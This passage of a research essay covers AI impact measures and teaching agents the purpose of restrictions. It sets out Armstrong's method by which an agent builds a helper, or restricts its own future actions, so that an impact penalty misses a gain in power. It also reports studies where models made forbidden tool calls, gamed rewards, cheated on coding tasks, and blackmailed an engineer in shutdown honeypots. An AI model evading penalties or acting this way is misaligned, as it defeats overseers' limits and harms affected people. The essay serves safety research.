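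This removes interference because the larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so no later task can be worth more than γ^N′, which is what the agent gets by doing nothing. The added reward therefore never gives the agent a reason to act, so any such reason must come from its real task.

This holds in a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result. Suppose that a visitor comes in one day in ten and breaks the vase. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor, but it also shouldn't break the vase on the other nine days. The designer would have to know whether the visitor would have broken the vase that day. In a simulator, the designer can find this out by replaying the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it elsewhere.

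In tests, they counted how often agents interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect in four other small worlds. The last two are versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls to reach them sooner. One comparison method rewards the agent for staying able to return to its starting state:

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
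|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Later tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Later tasks without a baseline, estimated | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Later tasks with a baseline, estimated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact version with a baseline made no mistakes, but it ran out of memory in the world with three coins. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle that world, but agents using it still trapped about one box per run.

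The researchers set β as high as they could while the agent still earned its full task reward or, with the estimated version, at least 90% of it. A designer could set β this way without a hidden safety score, which the earlier tests of relative reachability used to choose the weight.

In deterministic worlds, rewarding an agent for later tasks gives it the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, so this method also ignores gains in ability. When Krakovna and colleagues combined that baseline with penalties only for losses of ability, their agents disabled an off-switch. An agent rewarded for later tasks might well do the same.

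### A helper that keeps the number level

AUP was supposed to penalize gains in ability, but it measures only what the agent itself could do. Stuart Armstrong argues that the agent can therefore avoid the penalty by building a subagent and letting it become powerful instead.

*Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could get powerful, gives a simple case. A robot's goal is for somebody to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Devices along the corridor would let it teleport anywhere, which stands for becoming very powerful. The auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot could get to. The robot starts two moves from a device. Moving closer would raise its attainable utility and moving away would lower it. So far the penalty works, because if it is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest device.

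Armstrong then leaves parts for a second robot within reach:

1. The first robot assembles the second without moving from its place. Its best way to the red button is still to walk to a device, so its attainable utility stays the same and it incurs no penalty.
2. It switches the second robot on and does nothing from then on. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing is never penalised, because its action and the baseline are identical.
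3. The second robot walks to a device, learns to teleport and presses the blue button.

If the walk would take at least three turns longer than building the second robot, the first robot does better by building.

A powerful helper would normally make its builder more able too, which would increase the penalty. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how programming the helper can avoid this. If the builder pursues the auxiliary reward, the helper keeps it exactly as successful as it would have been before. Otherwise, the helper can act freely. The penalty depends on how well the builder *would* do if it pursued the auxiliary reward, and the helper's programming keeps that unchanged. Because the builder never actually pursues that reward, the helper is never restricted in practice.

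The office's agent could take over the other team's machines in the same way. If nobody takes them, its scores for the letters, the sales forecast and the plants are still 20, 10 and 20:

| Who takes the machines | Letters | Forecast | Plants | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| A helper that obeys the agent | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| A helper that refuses the agent's requests for these three jobs | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

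The other team loses its machines in every row, but in the last row the agent incurs no penalty. A check at the machines would stop both the agent and the helper.

### What the argument assumes

Armstrong assumes that the agent can build the helper without noticeably changing its attainable utilities along the way, and can program the helper however it likes. Turner replied that he accepted the example, but that it implicitly gives the agent the extra abilities to send requests and write arbitrary programs. That matters for a robot in a grid, but an office agent that can write and run software already has those abilities.

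The reward must also be for the result, whoever produces it. Armstrong says that if the agent had to press the button itself, the helper could carry the agent there. The helper needs some way to tell whether the agent that built it is pursuing the auxiliary reward, such as watching which way the agent moves. The agent must also give up control of the helper, because if it can order the helper to the red button, it can in effect reach the button.

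The helper is sometimes still partly restricted. If the calculation assumes that the builder does nothing, and the builder really does nothing, the helper can't tell the imagined case from the real one. It then faces a weaker limit, under which it may gain the power to press the red button but must not press it. In Armstrong's terms, a restriction on having a power has become a restriction on using it.

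Penalties for lost ability are harder to get round. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to a helper that won't obey it, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty. Armstrong therefore thinks the argument undermines AUP much more than relative reachability. Naiff and Goel are less reassured, because a powerful agent has so many options that it could do great damage and still be able to achieve its own goals. They add that persuading a person to act would work just as well for the agent as building a helper.

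One possible repair, adding the helper's abilities to the agent's own, would require the designer to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong imagines a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning, just as a program might keep a simple robot from turning, yet it would be strange to ask how well the boulder could do if it wanted to reach the button.

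The agent may not need a helper. If it can make itself unable to turn while walking, it can pass close to the red button without penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button. The measure depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can alter it by restricting its own later actions.

A penalty based on the state of the world avoids this problem. Armstrong and Levinstein's, for example, compares the world with and without the AI, so it counts the helper's effects like any others. But every such penalty relies on the agent's own predictions. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent could revise its model of the world until its plans seemed harmless, and they found little research on preventing that.

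### Measuring ability at the agent's own goal

Turner responded by using the agent's own reward as the auxiliary reward. He reasoned that an agent usually seeks power to do better at its own goal. A helper can limit the agent's ability to water plants without hindering that goal, but limiting the agent's ability to achieve the goal itself would hinder it.

Let V_R(s) be the most task reward, R, that the agent can expect from state s, and let V_AUP(s) be the most it can expect after the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so

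V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s), for every state s

If the penalty keeps V_R from rising much, V_AUP can't rise far either, since V_R is its ceiling. (It could still rise as far as that ceiling, as Turner acknowledged.)

He made further changes so that the agent could still be useful. The penalty ignores reward the agent earns immediately and counts only increases in what it could earn later:

penalty = λ × max(E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

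Here s′ is the state after the agent's action and s″ is the state after one step of doing nothing. The denominator is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for that step. Dividing by this loss keeps the penalty from becoming negligible when each step changes the agent's prospects only slightly. In the off-switch test, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas an agent with the original one-step version disabled it at any λ up to 1.

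Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that exempting immediate reward is safe only if it is safe for the agent to pursue that reward. The exemption would be unsafe, for example, if an office agent could finish the forms in a single step by taking someone's machines.

Armstrong also found a way round the new penalty, using an objection first raised by a researcher who writes as Ofer. Suppose the agent can finish building a helper by noon. It programs the helper to pursue R, but to hold the agent back for an hour first if the helper is ready at noon. If the agent pauses building for an hour, the helper is ready at one o'clock and starts on R at once. The helper starts on R at one in both cases, so the expected reward is the same whether the agent builds or pauses, and the penalty, which depends on the difference, is zero. Once the helper exists, the agent can avoid every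 later penalty by doing nothing for ever.

Turner's inequality is still true, but it doesn't prevent this. It limits V_AUP to V_R, while the fault is in how the penalty detects a rise in V_R. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that the underlying problem is an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, but they disagreed about how serious it was. Turner expected a better design to solve it, because earlier objections that seemed fatal had turned out to be fixable. That is modest evidence, particularly because none of his other repairs had resolved this objection, and he accepted this as a sign that it was harder.

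Turner has since added a note to his proposal warning that it treats a reward as if it specified the agent's goal, which he now considers a serious misconception. In his later view, rewards shape what an agent learns but do not necessarily become its goal. The inequality would then be of little use for predicting how a trained agent behaves.

### Ranking low impact above the task

Another repair gives low impact a fixed place among several safety rules. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) sets out five separate scores for a *corrigible* agent, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. In descending order of weight, the scores reward the agent for deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task.

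The impact score adapts AUP to an agent that can't be sure what state the world is in. Let b be its beliefs before it acts, expressed as probabilities, and b′ its beliefs afterwards. The penalty is

(1/k) × Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|, summed over k auxiliary objectives

where uᵢ scores each state from 0 to 1, and E_b[uᵢ] is its average under the beliefs b. Suppose one objective is a working off-switch, and an action would lower its probability from 95% to 70%. A second objective would stay the same and a third would rise from 0.80 to 0.85. The penalty is (0.25 + 0 + 0.05)/3, or 0.1.

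Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. With suitable weights, every optimal agent waits, leaves its off switch working, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. The weights must differ enough that a higher-priority score always outweighs the lower-priority ones. If the task score ranges from −1 to 1 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.01, the impact weight must be more than 200 times the task weight. This prevents the agent from trading safety for reward, but it also prevents the agent from accepting side effects that the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if any auxiliary objective depends on the eggs.

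A later theorem covers several rounds and agents that learn their scores imperfectly. It bounds the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The conditions are severe, though. The theorem needs a safety margin for the impact score that is greater than

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

where α₁ to α₅ are the weights in descending order, B is the largest possible task score and γ is the discount on later rounds. This margin can't be larger than α₄, but the sum in brackets is more than four times α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. The bound also weakens quickly with time. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the agent's errors by more than a billion. The theorem therefore says little about an agent that has to plan a week's work.

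Nayebi also assumes that any subagent inherits all five scores. This excludes Armstrong's helper by definition, so the impact penalty doesn't have to handle it. Outside that assumption, Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. The impact measure would also need richer data to work for agents that use tools for hours.

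### Whether a measure can do without human values

Lindner and colleagues doubt that impact measures let designers avoid describing what people value, an apparent advantage of the approach. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty of λ points for each tonne of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions give the same output, worth 100 points, but one releases 10 tonnes of mostly toxic waste and the other releases 20 tonnes of oxygen. The scores are 100 − 10λ and 100 − 20λ, so the AI prefers the toxic reaction at every positive λ. When λ is above 10, both scores are negative and the AI shuts the plant.

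Turner asked why some researchers were pessimistic about impact measures. Krakovna's main worry was that random objectives, applied to the real world, might mostly reward irrelevant details such as the arrangement of air molecules. She thought it might be impossible to design a measure that was both useful and free of human values. Turner answered that AUP measures the agent's ability to achieve things, not changes in the world's state. Power helps with almost any objective, so a large gain in power should be detectable even with meaningless objectives. This is a reasonable defence of AUP as a limit on power, but it doesn't help with the chemical plant, where the agent can choose toxic waste without becoming more powerful.

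Krakovna thought an impact measure could depend on values, as long as it was easier to design than a full account of them. Naiff and Goel give some reasons to expect that it would be easier. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it has a large impact. A designer can also err on the side of caution by counting an action as impactful if it would be impactful for anybody, and lose only some usefulness.

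Small actions with unpredictable effects are harder to handle, because even moving around may change next month's weather. Lindner and colleagues say that a high weight on the penalty would stop the agent from doing anything, while a low one might let it cause a hurricane, because the measure can't distinguish the hurricane from ordinary changes in the weather. An agent that predicts better would face this problem more often. Krakovna was more hopeful about measures based on ability, because breaking a vase makes vase-related goals harder whatever the weather does.

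Paul Christiano questioned whether low impact would help with the dangers he expects. He thinks the world is more likely to go wrong over months or years, as people rely on AI systems they understand less and less, than through one system having a larger impact than anybody wanted. If people need AI to help them manage rapid change, it isn't clear what "low impact" should mean. The problem is simpler for the office, which mostly wants everything except the forms to stay as it is.

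### Choosing the weight

Armstrong and Levinstein warned that designers who lower the penalty's weight step by step might skip past the safe settings. Turner answered that a wide enough gap between the penalties for reasonable and catastrophic plans would prevent this, and suggested a factor of ten.

Suppose a useful plan gains 0.5 and has an impact of 1, while a catastrophic plan gains 1 and has an impact of 10. The agent prefers the useful plan to doing nothing once the penalty weight λ falls below 0.5, and it prefers the catastrophic plan only once λ falls below about 0.056. A designer who lowers λ by half at each step can't skip the range between these two values. But if the catastrophic plan's impact were only 1.5, it would become worthwhile at about 0.67, before the useful plan did. The agent would go straight from doing nothing to the catastrophic plan, and no weight would make it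 choose the useful one.

The tests so far can't show whether a real measure keeps such plans ten times apart. Most took place in small grids where nothing catastrophic could happen, and even SafeLife is a game. Krakovna thought the best way to find out whether her concerns were fatal was to test the measures in larger environments, such as Atari games. Turner also noted that competitors may set the weight too low or leave the penalty out, a problem no measure can solve by itself.

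Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact score could prompt the agent to ask its designer for guidance, rather than reduce its reward. This use of impact measures depends less on the weight. The office's agent would ask before taking the other team's machines, and the office could say whether they were free. The plan would still have to score high for the agent to ask, so a helper that kept the score low would also prevent the agent from asking.

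## Teaching an agent what a restriction is for

The remedies so far work without telling the agent why the office set its cap. The office could instead convey the reason through examples of what it forbids, records of how people have done the job, or a direct statement.

### Patches as examples

Stuart Armstrong has proposed that an AI learn what its designers want to prevent from the patches they add to its rules. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers add the patch "don't break white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. They forbid breaking blue vases, then red ones, then mauve-turquoise ones. Armstrong wants the robot to infer from these patches that it shouldn't break any vases. Even a single patch requires some generalization, because "white vase" has to cover white vases in every room and every kind of light. He hopes that a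 rich enough set of patches would let an AI infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children, but he leaves open whether it could.

One reader objected that nobody would write such narrow patches. If a grandfather shouts at a child for breaking a white vase while sweeping the shop, the child doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. The grandfather might also teach the child a way of sweeping that puts less of the stock at risk. A general enough patch does avoid the problem when the designer can name what the harmful routes share, as the office can with total spending. But the child understands the purpose of the scolding from one example, and Armstrong wants the AI to have that ability.

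### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose the office forbids the commercial text-recognition service and free trial accounts with cloud companies, without saying why. At least four readings fit both patches:

| Reading | Outside typists | Another team's machines | Free software on the office's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid those two services | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use no computing power beyond the office's own | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
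| Show the forms to nobody outside the office | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use nothing that comes from outside the office | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

If the office is worried about confidentiality, an agent that avoids only the two services will leak the forms by hiring typists. An agent that uses nothing from outside will keep the forms safe but give up the free software, which the office would have gladly let it use.

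Giving an agent more examples clarifies a restriction slowly. If there are 20 possible routes and the office has ruled on five, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways to sort the other 15 into allowed and forbidden. Each further ruling only halves that number, so the agent needs some reason to prefer one reading over another. The office also has to give examples of what it allows, because forbidden examples can't rule out the broadest reading, which is that the agent should do nothing.

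Kovalenko and Redchych found both kinds of misreading when they trained small language models to use tools (*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, 2026). Models that learned to decline when the right tool was missing did not learn to decline off-topic requests. The opposite misreading occurred when stock refusals in public training data taught one model to avoid calling tools at all. Its accuracy on part of a public tool-calling test fell from 88.0 to 31.4, and recovered to 84.8 when the researchers filtered out the refusals. Penalising examples of bad calls added nothing beyond what the models learned from good ones. This is discouraging for Armstrong's proposal, because patches are examples of what not to do, though larger models may learn more from them.

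A preference for simple rules would solve the vase problem, since "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, but it may favour the wrong rule when a person supplies the patches. Armstrong asks whether an AI could learn from patches without just learning to manipulate the human. The office's supervisor can only forbid what she notices, so every patch she writes also fits the rule "don't let the supervisor see anything she would object to". An agent that adopted this rule would keep using the same routes but describe them more guardedly. To distinguish this rule from the intended one, the office would need cases where the two conflict, such as harm that an auditor finds weeks after the supervisor approved the work.

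### Inferring a constraint from what people avoid

Staff who have done the job before may have followed an unwritten rule, which an agent could infer from their records. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the field as using expert demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that experts respect. Much of the field builds on *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019).

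They assume that the agent already knows what the experts were trying to achieve. Let R(ξ) be the total reward for route ξ. Experts choose better routes more often but not always, so the probability of a route is proportional to e^R(ξ). A constraint, C, removes some routes and leaves the experts to choose among the rest. If every one of N demonstrations respects C, their joint probability is

P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)ᴺ) × Π e^R(ξ), multiplied over the demonstrations in D

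where Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all the routes that C allows. If any demonstration breaks C, the probability is zero. The rewards are fixed, so only Z(C) depends on the constraint. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing anything the experts did.

Suppose that, with no rule, staff would use the commercial service for 40% of jobs, outside typists for 30%, another team's idle machines for 20% and free software for 10%. The records show six jobs, all done on borrowed machines or with free software:

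| Possible rule | Probability it removes | Likelihood of the six jobs, compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No commercial service | 40% | 21 times |
| Nothing that shows the forms to outsiders | 70% | 1,372 times |
| Nothing that costs the office extra | 70% | 1,372 times |
| No borrowed machines | 20% | 0 |

The agent can infer a rule only from cases where people turned down an option that tempted them. The records strongly suggest that something kept staff away from both the service and the typists, but confidentiality and thrift explain this equally well. A thousand more jobs with the same four options would not show which explanation is right. Jobs where staff could also use a free trial account would, because the account costs nothing but shows the forms to outsiders. Paid overtime for staff who are allowed to see the forms would work too, because it costs money without exposing them.

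The method also misses bans on things nobody wanted to do. Scobee and Sastry tested it on a nine-by-nine grid, where simulated agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. With 100 demonstrations, it found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which the agents would rarely have done anyway. This is a serious gap for an office agent, which might rent several hundred machines for one afternoon. No clerk would think of doing that, so the clerks' records can't show whether the office would object.

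The list of possible constraints matters too. If the method can forbid any combination of actions, it will always fit best by forbidding everything the experts didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when the next would barely improve the fit. They tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and three that it didn't.

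A single lapse can prevent the method from inferring a rule. If one clerk had used outside typists in an emergency, the formula would give the confidentiality rule a likelihood of zero. The original method also assumes that the result of each action is certain. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to uncertain results and to experts who tolerate some risk.

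Because the method keeps constraints separate from the reward, an agent could in principle apply a constraint learned in one job to another job with a different goal. To do so, it must describe the constraint in terms that fit both jobs. A ban on certain squares of floor is useless in another room, but a ban on showing forms to outsiders applies wherever the agent can recognise an outsider. The agent must also have been right about what the experts wanted. If it missed that staff avoided the typists only because the typists were slow, it would mistake a preference for a rule.

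*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) reports a more modest kind of transfer. In a pendulum example, constraints inferred on a simplified model with discrete states transferred well to the original continuous system. An agent could rely on these constraints more when the model approximated the system more closely. An office agent has to transfer a rule to routes and tools that nobody has modelled.

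### Keeping to approved cases and asking about the rest

An agent that can't tell which reading of a restriction is right could consider every reading that fits everything it has seen. It would take a route if all of these readings allow it, reject the route if all of them forbid it, and otherwise ask a person. This is one way to build a *conservative concept*, which treats anything unlike the approved cases as not approved.

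If H contains only confidentiality and thrift, the agent can use the free software and must avoid the commercial service. It has to ask about the free trial, which fits thrift but conflicts with confidentiality, and about staff overtime, which fits confidentiality but conflicts with thrift. If the office has only one reason, an answer about either option would show which reason it is.

The result depends on which readings the agent considers. If H includes every possible rule, the agent can only repeat approved cases exactly. If H leaves out the real reason, its readings may all give the same wrong answer, so the agent never asks. An agent that instead measures similarity to approved cases can also miss the difference that matters. If the office has approved small purchases from the commercial service, the same purchase on a bill due next month looks almost identical unless the agent compares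 due dates.

Asking also has a cost. Let q be the probability that a route does harm, H꜀ the cost of that harm and c the cost of interrupting somebody. If the person always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

q × H꜀ > c

If harm subtracts 500 points and an interruption subtracts five, the agent should ask whenever the risk of harm is above 1%. But too many questions can lead people to approve everything out of habit, as OpenAI warns in its *Model Spec*. The formula also assumes that harm counts in the agent's score. An agent scored only on finished forms has a reason not to ask, because the person might refuse.

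Agents told to ask for missing information don't necessarily learn to do so. Kovalenko and Redchych used the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to tell models to ask when they lacked required information. They then set new tasks in which it was unclear which contact the user meant, and none of the trained versions learned to ask. ImpossibleBench had better results with larger models. Giving them an explicit option to request help sharply reduced cheating in two of them.

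### Whether refusals in conversation carry over to tools

An agent that has learned the purpose of a restriction should apply the restriction however it acts. Refusals are a convenient test of this because developers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests in conversation. For example, an agent that won't describe how to misuse patient records should also refuse to retrieve them for that misuse.

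Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces such as a drug company and a law firm. They counted cases in which a model tried a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs. In 167 of those cases, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Some models may have made the call to find out more and refused once they saw the result, but in real use they would already have opened the records.

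The safety instructions raised the share of runs with no forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. But Claude led mostly because it used tools less often. With neutral instructions, only 11% to 24% of the runs in which a model called any tool were free of forbidden calls, depending on the model. Blocking the forbidden calls with software reduced leaks of personal data but did not detectably reduce how often models attempted the calls.

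Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made a closer comparison. They wrote matched versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools, and looked only at requests that the model had refused in chat. The last two columns show how the result changed with the system prompt:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal | With neutral instructions | With safety reminders |
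|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R did best overall largely because it rarely acted. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is imperfect because the versions for models with tools also named the tools to use, so both the wording and the channel changed. All five models are open and fairly small, so the results may not hold for current frontier models.

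The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models and found that, in four of the five, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The pattern seems to affect whether a model acts more than whether it chooses a safe action.

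Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small trial in which researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests, none involving tools. In three cases, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls while still handling the ordinary tasks in the test. The same training did not transfer cleanly to other models, and the researchers ran it only once on each model.

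*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Anthropic's own training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour took place in conversations without tools, and the researchers think this largely explains why the model misbehaved when it acted as an agent. In later experiments, they added descriptions of tools to some of the training conversations and varied the system prompts. The models improved faster on tests of agents, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

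Training against one kind of misbehaviour has also only partly reduced other kinds. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues found that training away mild reward gaming reduced serious reward gaming but did not remove it.

### Whether reasons generalise better than examples

The most encouraging results for teaching purposes come from the same Anthropic work. Kutasov and colleagues used *honeypots*, staged situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over three honeypots:

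| Additional training | Took the unethical option |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the assistant declined the option | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it declined and reasoned about its values | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of correct behaviour had little effect until the responses also gave reasons for the behaviour. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This training matched the best result in the table with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, even though the conversations involved no tools and the assistant was not the one tempted. The model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on situations like the test. When the researchers skipped the step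 in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's published principles more closely, the rate rose to 19%.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. The instructions that produced the better responses also told the assistant to be open and to leave final decisions to people, and the rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from exploiting its rewards if training encouraged it to.

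A much simpler experiment shows why the comparison needs care. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then gave it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers to the new questions. When every training response also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, it boxed 94.5%. When the responses instead included a neutral sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set, it still boxed 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain.

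The successful sentence states a rule without giving a reason for it, so the experiment shows that stating a rule can help a model apply it more widely than examples do, but provides little evidence on whether explaining the rule helps further. Without the neutral sentence for comparison, most of the improvement would have seemed to come from the successful sentence's meaning. The same researchers found that later training on harmless material could erase a behaviour that a larger model had learned from alignment training. An office would therefore need to retest its agent after every update.

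*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) compared rules with and without reasons more directly. The researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on three sets of principles containing the same five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The first set gave no reason for the rules. The second said the rules applied because the model's constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, a commitment to American interests. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule. The reasons made little difference before or after this further training.

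But the reasons they tested could not have helped much with substitutes. Saying that America's lead in AI depends on trust may give a model a motive to avoid harm, but it doesn't help the model decide whether a particular action is harmful. "We set this cap because the forms are confidential" does help, because the agent can work out from it that it should worry about outside typists but not about idle machines in the next room. The study also covers only one model, with one training run for each set of principles.

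Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether training in conversation carries over to action. While they trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, they mixed in conversations that rewarded following the principles, including the rule against gaming evaluations. On later coding tests, these models cheated as much as models trained without the conversations. The test was demanding because the coding tasks rewarded the opposite behaviour at the same time, but a real agent may also face rewards that conflict with its instructions.

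Kovalenko and Redchych tried rules based on what an action does. In their simulated office, each tool has a label for its effect, such as reading data or making an irreversible change. The system prompt requires the model to get confirmation before any irreversible action. The same rule should apply in an online shop, where placing an order is irreversible, like sending an email. Training raised one model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in a shop with tools that were not in its training.

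The habit of asking for confirmation transferred less well. Without the effect labels, the model seemed to associate confirmation with particular tool names, and it lost much of the habit in the shop. Showing it the labels helped only a little. Even when the model had the general rule in words and could see which tools it applied to, it still behaved partly as if it had learned a list of tools.

### How to test for real generalisation

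A test can show that an agent has learned what a restriction is for only if it offers the agent harmful substitutes that were absent from its training and that serve its goal as well as the ones it was trained on. Most of the tests above don't do this. In the comparisons of chat and tools, the request itself is harmful, so the agent has no harmless goal to reach by another route. In the simulated shop, the agent can get confirmation and still finish its task, so obeying the rule barely hinders it.

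The office could build a better test from its own job. It would sort the harmful routes into families, such as paying outsiders, borrowing machines and deferring bills, and keep some whole families out of training. Withholding only single routes would make the test too easy, because an agent that had learned to avoid one typing agency would probably avoid another. Each withheld route should earn the agent as high a score as the harmful routes in training, and a higher score than any harmless route. Otherwise the agent might ignore the withheld route only because another route scored better.

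The test also needs harmless routes that resemble forbidden ones, to catch an agent that has learned to avoid too much. The results should count separately the runs in which the agent finished the task harmlessly, asked, gave up or did harm. Otherwise, an agent that never acts would look perfectly safe.

To find out whether the reason itself made a difference, the office could train two copies of the agent with the same cap and the same forbidden examples, the commercial service and outside typists. It would tell one copy that the cap protects money and the other that it protects confidentiality. A third copy would get a neutral sentence of the same length. Each of the first two should then treat the free trial and staff overtime differently:

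| Reason given in training | Free trial account | Paid overtime for staff who may see the forms |
|---|---|---|
| Saving money | Use it | Avoid it |
| Confidentiality | Avoid it | Use it |

A list of forbidden routes could not produce this pattern, because both copies would have the same list. General caution could not produce it either, because it would lead both copies to avoid both routes. The office would also need many runs, since an agent that does no harm in 20 runs could still do harm more than one time in ten. It would need about 300 harmless runs in a row to be 95% confident that the agent does harm less than 1% of the time on routes like those tested.
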